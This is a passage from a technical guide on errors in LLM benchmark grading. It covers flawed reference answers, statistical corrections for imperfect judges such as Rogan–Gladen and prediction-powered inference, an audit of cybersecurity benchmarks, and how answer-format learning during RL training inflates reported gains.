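| The grader | it misjudged whether the answer matches a sound reference | repair the grader and re-score every model |
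| The reference answer | an independent solution contradicts it | correct it and re-score every model |
| The question | it lacks a condition or has several readings | correct it and run every model again, or remove it |

For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), two mathematicians examined 100 of GPT-5's answers to olympiad problems on which two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, disagreed. The reference answer was wrong or incomplete in 11 cases, and the question was badly posed in three. In the rest, Omni-Judge, a grader trained for this benchmark, was wrong 96.4% of the time, and GPT-5 mini was usually right.

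One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$ and $81 + 4 = 85 = 5 \times 17$. GPT-5 correctly answered that the solutions are all the pairs with $m^2 + n^2 = 5(mn - 1)$. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to trust the reference and rejected this answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

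GPT-5 flagged 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture as lacking the information needed to solve them, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so comparing the two judges would have exposed only one of these faulty questions.

Errors can survive even in a benchmark that experts wrote and vetted, such as FrontierMath. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI re-scored the stored answers and found that five model versions had solved the problem. The other was in the question. Epoch AI corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10%, and two of them solved it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage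 points.

A wider review followed. On 11 May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were right, but waited for people to check them before changing any scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

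| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Correcting them raised scores overall but left the rankings similar, so the old scores had understated what the models could do but still gave a reasonable idea of which ones were better. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, which would be hard to explain if many reference answers were still wrong.

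Evaluators should also check some of the reference answers that models matched. If they check only the questions that models appear to get wrong, nearly every correction will raise a score. A correction can also turn an accepted answer into a wrong one. Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of a public FrontierMath problem that several models had answered correctly as written. Correcting the wording changed the question, so the models' stored answers were answers to the old version.

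## Correcting a score for the grader's errors

An evaluator can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample of responses. With these two rates, the evaluator can estimate the score that a perfect grader would have given, without reading every response. This corrects only the total score and doesn't show which responses the grader marked wrongly.

### From the observed score to the true accuracy

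Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy, $q_1$ the grader's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. A share $\theta$ of the responses are correct, and the grader accepts $q_1$ of them. The remaining $1-\theta$ are wrong, and the grader accepts $1-q_0$ of those. The observed score $p$ is therefore, on average:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + (1-q_0)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

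$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their estimator in 1978 to calculate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A grader that accepts a wrong answer is like a screening test that gives a healthy person a positive result.

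The same observed score can mean very different things. Suppose a strict grader and a lenient grader each report 78%:

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99% | 80% |
| Calculation | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.58 / 0.75 |
| Estimated true accuracy | 90.6% | 77.3% |
| Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 responses | 127 | 39 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 responses | 1 | 45 |

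The lenient grader makes about 84 errors per 1,000 responses, but the score it gives is less than a percentage point too high because the errors nearly cancel. They cancel completely when the true accuracy is $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 80% for this grader. The observed score is too high when true accuracy is below 80% and too low when it is above. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 42.5%.

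A correction can therefore change some scores much more than others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar criticisms. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the observed rate is about 20%. The formula leaves an observed rate of 20% unchanged but lowers one of 5% to 2.1%.

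The formula can also give impossible results. With the strict grader, the observed score should lie between 1% (if every answer is wrong) and 86% (if every answer is correct). A score of 88% would give an estimated accuracy of 102%. Either chance has pushed the score up, or the error rates don't apply to these responses. If $q_0+q_1=1$, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. The formula then divides by zero, and the score contains no information about accuracy.

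### How uncertain the corrected score is

The evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates, and mistakes in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. If the strict grader's sensitivity were 83% instead of 86%, the estimated accuracy would be 93.9% instead of 90.6%.

Let $n$ be the number of graded responses, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the numbers of correct and wrong responses in a separate labelled sample. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

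$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the observed score, the specificity and the sensitivity. The denominator contains $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. A one-point error in the observed score becomes 1.2 points after correction when $J$ is 0.85, and five points when $J$ is 0.2.

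One of these terms can be much larger than the others. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in a survey tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. For one catalogue of films, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

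Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an adjusted version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a grader with no observed errors doesn't count as perfect. In simulations with 1,000 graded responses, 200 labels, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the adjusted 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An ordinary interval around the observed score almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the grader's errors cancelled out.

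Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between correct and wrong responses. When both error rates are low, the interval is shortest at about:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

The evaluator first labels a small pilot sample, such as ten responses of each kind, to get rough error rates for this formula. For the strict grader, the best split of 200 labels is 186 correct responses and 14 wrong ones. With 1,000 graded responses, the plain variance formula gives a margin of ±6.1 points for this split, compared with ±7.9 for an equal split.

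Nobody knows whether a response is correct before labelling it, so to find 100 wrong responses from a model with 90.6% accuracy, a person would have to read about 1,000 drawn at random. A random sample of 200 would contain about 181 correct responses and 19 wrong ones, which is close to the ideal division. Planning the division helps more when the evaluator already has labelled responses to choose from.

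### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the labels only to measure the grader. But a person who labels 200 random responses from a model has also measured that model's accuracy directly. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes use of this. It measures how far the grader's score is from the human score on the labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the grader's score on the other responses:

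$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p - (p_L - \theta_L)$$

Here $p_L$ is the grader's score on the labelled sample and $\theta_L$ is the human score on that sample. Suppose people mark 180 of 200 responses correct and the grader accepts 154. The grader's score is 77%, which is 13 points below the human score of 90%. If the grader gives the remaining responses 78%, adding 13 points makes the corrected score 91%.

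With a poor grader, this method can be less precise than using the 200 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight $\lambda$, chosen from the data to minimise the variance:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \theta_L + \lambda(p-p_L)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the grader's scores out of the estimate. For the strict grader, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 90.4% in the example.

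The next table compares the methods on the two 78% cases, assuming 200 labels drawn at random and 1,000 further responses that only the grader has marked. The margins are for 95% intervals and come from the methods' standard variance formulas.

| Method | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±4.0 points | ±5.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.2 | ±6.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 | ±4.8 |
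| PPI++ | ±3.4 | ±4.2 |

In both cases, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the human score on 200 responses alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of graded responses is unlimited, both must exceed about 85% for the estimate to be more precise than hand labels at even one level of true accuracy. At 90%, it is more precise only for models with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough for the estimate to beat hand labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

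Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the last three rows holds generally for large random samples. In such samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference unless the grader is perfect, and PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance possible. In their simulations, when sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

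They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. A 96-point interval covers almost the entire range of possible percentages. These judges had to predict people's preferences, and their $J$ was only 0.14 to 0.46. A judge that matches short answers to a reference would usually do much better.

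*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to the strict grader, because it marks 87% of responses correctly and the model answers 90.6% correctly. With unlimited responses marked by the strict grader, 200 labels would give an estimate as precise as about 310 labels alone. With the lenient grader, which is more accurate than the model, they would match about 470.

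With very few labels, it may be worth accepting some extra bias to get a less variable estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the accuracy and both error rates together in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, but restrict the error rates to ranges that the labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

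Rogan–Gladen can, in principle, correct the scores of many models with one set of labels, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for every model, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each model. Adding a fixed number of points to every score would not work. The strict grader's score is 12.6 points too low for a model with 90.6% accuracy. A model with 30% accuracy would score 26.5%, and adding the same 12.6 points would give 39.1%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 30% because it allows for the larger number of wrong answers.

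### When the error rates differ between models

This assumption fails when the grader can't read one model's usual answer format. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 80%. The grader rejects every wrong answer, but it accepts 95% of model A's correct answers and only 60% of model B's, because B often uses a notation that the grader can't parse.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
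| Observed score | 76.0% | 48.0% | 28.0 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 80.0% | 50.5% | 29.5 |
| Corrected with the average of both models' error rates | 98.1% | 61.9% | 36.1 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 |

Shared error rates make the false gap larger because, when two models share $q_0$ and $q_1$, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by $J$. As long as $J$ is positive, this can widen a gap but never reverse a ranking. A shared correction would therefore have left DeepSeek and Qwen models in the wrong places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose old grader often failed to parse their answers.

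Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with simulations and real data. In the simulations, one model was five points better than the other, and the judge's $J$ was 0.3 for the weaker model. When $J$ was 0.6 for the better model, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

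The real data came from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Because the questions are multiple choice, Fiedler could calculate the models' true accuracy. In biology, Gemma 3 12B scored 76.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, so Gemma 3 12B had a true lead of 4.8 points. The table gives the estimated lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

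| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction multiplied the error by about 2.2 with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 with Gemma 4 31B. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When the formula uses the judge's error rates on Qwen's responses, it counts most of Gemma's rejected responses as wrong and estimates Gemma's accuracy at 24%, less than a third of the true figure.

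Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the judge's $J$ for Gemma was so close to zero that the intervals became useless. Only PPI++ identified the right model, and it overestimated the lead. The judges had no reference answer and did unusually badly on this subject, so errors this large should be rarer when a judge only has to match answers.

The mathematics questions are closer to a normal evaluation. On these, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was only 0.3 points. The judges' $J$ was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the differences in $J$ between the models were small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. The PPI++ estimates were within 1.3 points of the truth.

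Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals, as a warning sign. An evaluator should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because opposite differences can cancel in $J$. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 64% when grading Gemma and 80% when grading Qwen, but its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma, and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. Applying the same correction to both models gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2.

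### What a correction can't settle

The same problem arises when an evaluator compares prompts instead of models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and used different follow-up prompts to press them for an answer. An automatic grader flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Its overall $F_1$ score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was high, at 0.916. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of harmless responses, depending on the prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, some of that spread could be due to chance.

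Crayton then had a language model rate 300 matched cases, in each of which one model had answered the same question under several prompts. A prompt that expressed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the automatic grader, but by only 2.3 points according to the language model rater, with an interval that included zero.

High overall agreement doesn't rule out such errors. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that correctly grades 95% of each model's responses can still make any one score five points too high or too low. Without further information, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only if their scores differ by more than ten points.

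For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried a Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates. The observed difference was 11.3 points and the rater's was 7.0. The corrected difference was 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so it didn't even establish which prompt had the higher rate. More labels would narrow this interval, but three other problems would remain:

- **The labelled sample may not match the responses being scored.** Crayton measured the error rates on one set of responses and applied them to another.
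- **The labels may be wrong.** Crayton's raters were language models, and two of them disagreed on 4.75% of responses. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference would be enough to erase it.
- **The two conditions may not measure the same thing.** One prompt told the models to assume that the film existed. A model that then describes the film is following instructions, so no correction can make its answers comparable with those under a neutral prompt.

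Crayton therefore recommends labelling the same cases under both conditions and checking the difference directly. This takes a lot of labelling, since the 300 cases required 2,400 ratings with four prompts and two raters.

### When to correct, label or replace

If the grader's errors have a common cause, such as a notation it can't read, the best option is to repair or replace the grader. Re-scoring stored responses takes little effort, and it fixes the individual marks as well as the total. Replacement is also best when $J$ is low, because every correction then depends almost entirely on the hand labels. There is no fixed threshold, but a grader with a sensitivity and specificity below about 85% is a poor basis for a Rogan–Gladen correction.

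A correction is useful for the errors that remain after such repairs if they are scattered and the labelled sample represents the responses being scored. PPI++ is the better default when there are labels for every model. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when the evaluator needs to reuse error rates for a new model, but only after the evaluator has checked a sample of that model's responses. The report should give the raw score, the corrected score with its interval, both error rates and the number of labels used for each.

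More hand labels are worth collecting when the corrected interval is too wide to support a decision, when the labeled sample includes only a few wrong responses, or when the grader's error rates seem to differ between models but the sample is too small to be sure. When two models have close scores, people should label both models' responses to the same questions. On a benchmark with only a few hundred questions, they may be able to label every response, which makes correction unnecessary.

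## Comparing models and reporting scores

A gap between two models' scores can come from their answers or from how the answers are formatted. If an evaluator re-scores both models' stored responses with a grader that reads every format either model uses, any part of the gap that disappears came from the format. If the prompt or a length limit lowered one model's score, the evaluator has to change that setting and run both models again.

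A gap can also be due to chance, especially on a small benchmark. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between runs. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

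### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They tested two commercial models, four general open-weight models and four models with extra training in cybersecurity. They found 15 kinds of failure, and every benchmark had at least two of them.

| Stage | Kind of failure | Largest measured effect |
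|---|---|---|
| Questions | nearly all test recall, or nearly all test analysis | over 95% of questions, in five benchmarks |
| Questions | the reference answer is wrong | 238 of 998 suspicious answers |
| Prompt | a placeholder in the answer template confuses the model | 90.9 points below other models |
| Prompt | the instructions conflict with the question | a single choice on 33.0% of questions that need several |
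| Prompt | the template doesn't suit the model | 48 points below other models |
| Running the model | the response stops too early | 85.9 points |
| Running the model | the token limit is too low | 81 points |
| Running the model | the paper and the code use different sampling settings | 40 points |
| Extraction and marking | two extraction or matching rules disagree | 79.7 points |
| Extraction and marking | unreadable responses don't count towards the score | 99.8 points |
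| Extraction and marking | lower numbers are better on one benchmark and worse on another | 5 ranks |
| Extraction and marking | the score changes with solved examples or step-by-step reasoning | 40 points |
| Combining scores | token probabilities and written responses give different results | 40.9 points |
| Combining scores | similar tasks have different rules for partial credit | 70 points |
| Combining scores | percentages have different denominators | 90.5 points |

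The 85.9-point loss came from a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends generation as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench used a line break, which works if the model replies with a single letter. But Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, and a line break in the reasoning ended every response before the answer. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, raised the token limit and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer, which recovered the lost points.

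GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because the benchmark limited output to five tokens, while the service running the model required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that the extractor counted as correct answers. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%.

Ignoring unreadable responses inflated Gemma-4's score on a task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. The benchmark could read only two of the model's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting the other responses as wrong gives 0.2%, and a procedure that could read them gave 70.9%.

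Most effects were much smaller than these worst cases. Changing the extraction or matching rules shifted scores by a median of 1.3 points, and switching between token probabilities and written responses shifted them by a median of 2.8 points.

Berriche and colleagues then reran all the models under a common procedure, with the same questions and reference answers. The table shows how far each model moved in the rankings.

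| Model | Largest rise on any benchmark | Largest fall on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-4 | 7 | none |
| Qwen3.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3 | none | 5 |
| GPT-OSS | 5 | 5 |
| Primus-Nemotron (cybersecurity) | 4 | 7 |
| Primus-Merged (cybersecurity) | none | 3 |
| Foundation-Sec (cybersecurity) | 2 | 6 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 (cybersecurity) | 3 | 4 |

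Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, all four cybersecurity models fell three to seven places, and the new ranking correlated at −0.47 with the old one. A buyer who relied on the old ranking could have paid for specialist training that gave no advantage on these questions.

When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions doesn't explain these changes in rank. The largest repairs don't explain all of them either. GPT-5.4 kept its place on SecEval, which would hardly be possible if the original ranking had used its score of 0.3%.

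The new rankings are not the only reasonable ones. Berriche and colleagues name four choices that other evaluators could make differently: how to extract answers, how to count unreadable responses, whether to give partial credit, and whether to use token probabilities. They did not measure chance variation in the responses by repeating the runs. A language model extracted and marked the answers, but a second judge agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts.

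### Identical settings or settings that suit each model

Identical settings make a comparison easy to reproduce, and they stop an evaluator from spending more effort on a favourite model. They also rule out better surrounding software as the reason one model scored higher.

This matters most for agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on SWE-Bench Pro. With a shared scaffold, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. Zhang and colleagues chose these results to support their argument, and some gaps between scaffolds may come partly from grading faults like the ones Liu found. Even so, a reader can't attribute a lead of a few points to the model without knowing which scaffold each model used.

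But identical settings can be unfair. Every model on RedSage-Bench had the same stop sequence, and it wiped out Qwen3.6's score. *R³L* (2026), a paper on a training method, compared boxed answers with answers inside `<answer>` tags. Two Qwen2.5 models each scored about seven points lower on GSM8K with the tags, while Llama-3.2-3B scored about the same with either format.

Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the sampling settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. In their tests, changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. As with prompts, the evaluator should choose these settings on questions that don't count towards the final score, and give every model the same number of tries.

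The two approaches can give different winners:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 62% | 68% | 68% |

Model A leads by eight points under setting 1 and trails by eight under setting 2. When each model uses its best setting, Model A leads by two. Someone who has to fit a model into existing software should compare the models under that software's settings, while someone who can adapt the software should compare each model at its best setting. A public report should ideally give both results, because its readers will have different uses for the models.

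### How a model can gain by learning the format

The same problem affects claims that training has improved a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers many questions and a grader gives each response a reward, usually 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. If the grader reads only boxed answers, the model learns both to box its answers and to get them right.

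In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the score gain after training can come from putting the answer in `\boxed{}`. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for a runner's average speed. Before training, it ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training in mathematics, it ended with `\boxed{B}`. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers credits only the second.

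Lyu re-scored the responses with an extractor that reads both forms and calculated:

$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{reported}}}$$

Here $g_{\text{reported}}$ is the gain measured with an extractor from public evaluation code, and $g_{\text{fixed}}$ is the gain measured with Lyu's own extractor. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain was 30.6 points with the public, box-only extractor and 9.8 points with Lyu's. The format share was therefore (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%.

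Lyu repeated this for four pairs of roughly seven-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, so the format share was 82%. When language models replaced Lyu's extractor on a sample of the responses, the share was 77%.

Even the 9.8-point gain on ARC-Challenge was probably an overestimate. A third extractor, which also accepts a letter in ordinary text, found more of the untrained model's answers and reduced the measured gain to 1.0 point.

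Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which extractors to apply, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in any published result. The share was also much lower, at 2.1%, for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training method, because the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to.

In mathematics, the effect depends on whether the untrained model already uses the required format. Lyu found almost no format gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K with extractors that read boxes, because the models boxed nearly all their answers before training too. But Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, required a number after `####` on GSM8K, and the format gains were large:

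| Model | Strict score before training | Strict score after training | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Math-Verify gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The strict extractor accepts only a number after `####`, while the lenient one uses the last number in the response when no number follows `####`. Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing from training when scored with the lenient extractor. Rewording the prompt alone raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B from 11.1% to 54.4% with the strict extractor, an increase about two thirds as large as the gain from training.

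Learning one format can also make a model worse at following another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put a number after `####` in 95.45% of responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues then trained it in five separate runs with rewards for boxed answers. In four of the runs, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost all the responses that didn't follow the requested format used a box instead. In the fifth, it rose by 2.5 points. A grader that accepted only answers after `####` could therefore give the model a lower mathematics score after training, even if it solved just as many problems.

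Score gains from better formatting can also look like transfer from one benchmark to another. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points but lenient accuracy by only three.

### Re-measuring the models before training

If an evaluation scores the untrained model too low, almost any training can appear to help. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (May 2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection to seven widely shared papers. They compared the papers' scores for untrained models with official figures and with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers' scores were much lower, and in several cases even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the other evaluations. They suspected that answer formats, parsing, sampling settings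 and token limits caused the low scores.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some unrelated to correctness. The model's MATH-500 score started at 49.4% and rose 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 21.4 with random rewards, and 13.8 with rewards for any response containing a non-empty answer box. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model at 64.3% before any of this training, slightly above the 63.2% that *Spurious Rewards* reported after training with the answer-box reward.

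A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page pointed out that a better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores, perhaps by the same 15 points, in which case the gains would be real. To settle this, someone would have to test both versions of each model with the same procedure. The essay's authors agreed that this would be better but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence, which is a weaker and more defensible claim than saying their results were wrong.

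*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the Spurious Rewards team, reported that the team's results held under several prompts. It also found that the untrained model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with meaningless placeholder text as the prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. The model therefore had no single correct starting score, and a gain from training means little unless it exceeds what a better prompt can achieve.

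Format explains only part of the results in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues found that training made the model write its reasoning as computer code more often, and these responses were more accurate. Rewards unrelated to correctness rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. Gupta and Joshi describe another explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

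Hochlehnert and colleagues did test models before and after training with the same procedure, using a grader that checks equivalence. (Ameya Prabhu co-wrote both this study and the essay.) The table shows some of their results, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
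| with SimpleRL-Zoo training | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 |
| with Oat-Zero training | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, before further training | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| with Open-RS1 training | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| with DeepScaleR training | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

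SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero still raised the MATH-500 score by 12.6 and 15.1 points, so a poor baseline can't explain all the benefit of this kind of training. But Open-RS1, whose developers had reported large gains, made no significant difference. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but showed no gain on AIME 2025, which suggests that the training had overfitted to the older problems.

### A model trained to be concise

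Using the same grader before and after training is a sensible rule, but it isn't always enough. Zhou's *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* includes results for two models trained to give shorter responses. The training taught each model to write as it would if the prompt asked it to be concise. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the average MATH-500 response from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. Zhou marked the responses with the three graders described earlier:

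| Model | Training | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C (Math-Verify) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | before | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | after | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | before | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | after | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 66 points under grader A but lowered it by 3.35 points under grader C. The trained model more often wrote the "Answer:" line that grader A requires, and its plainer notation matches the reference answer more easily.

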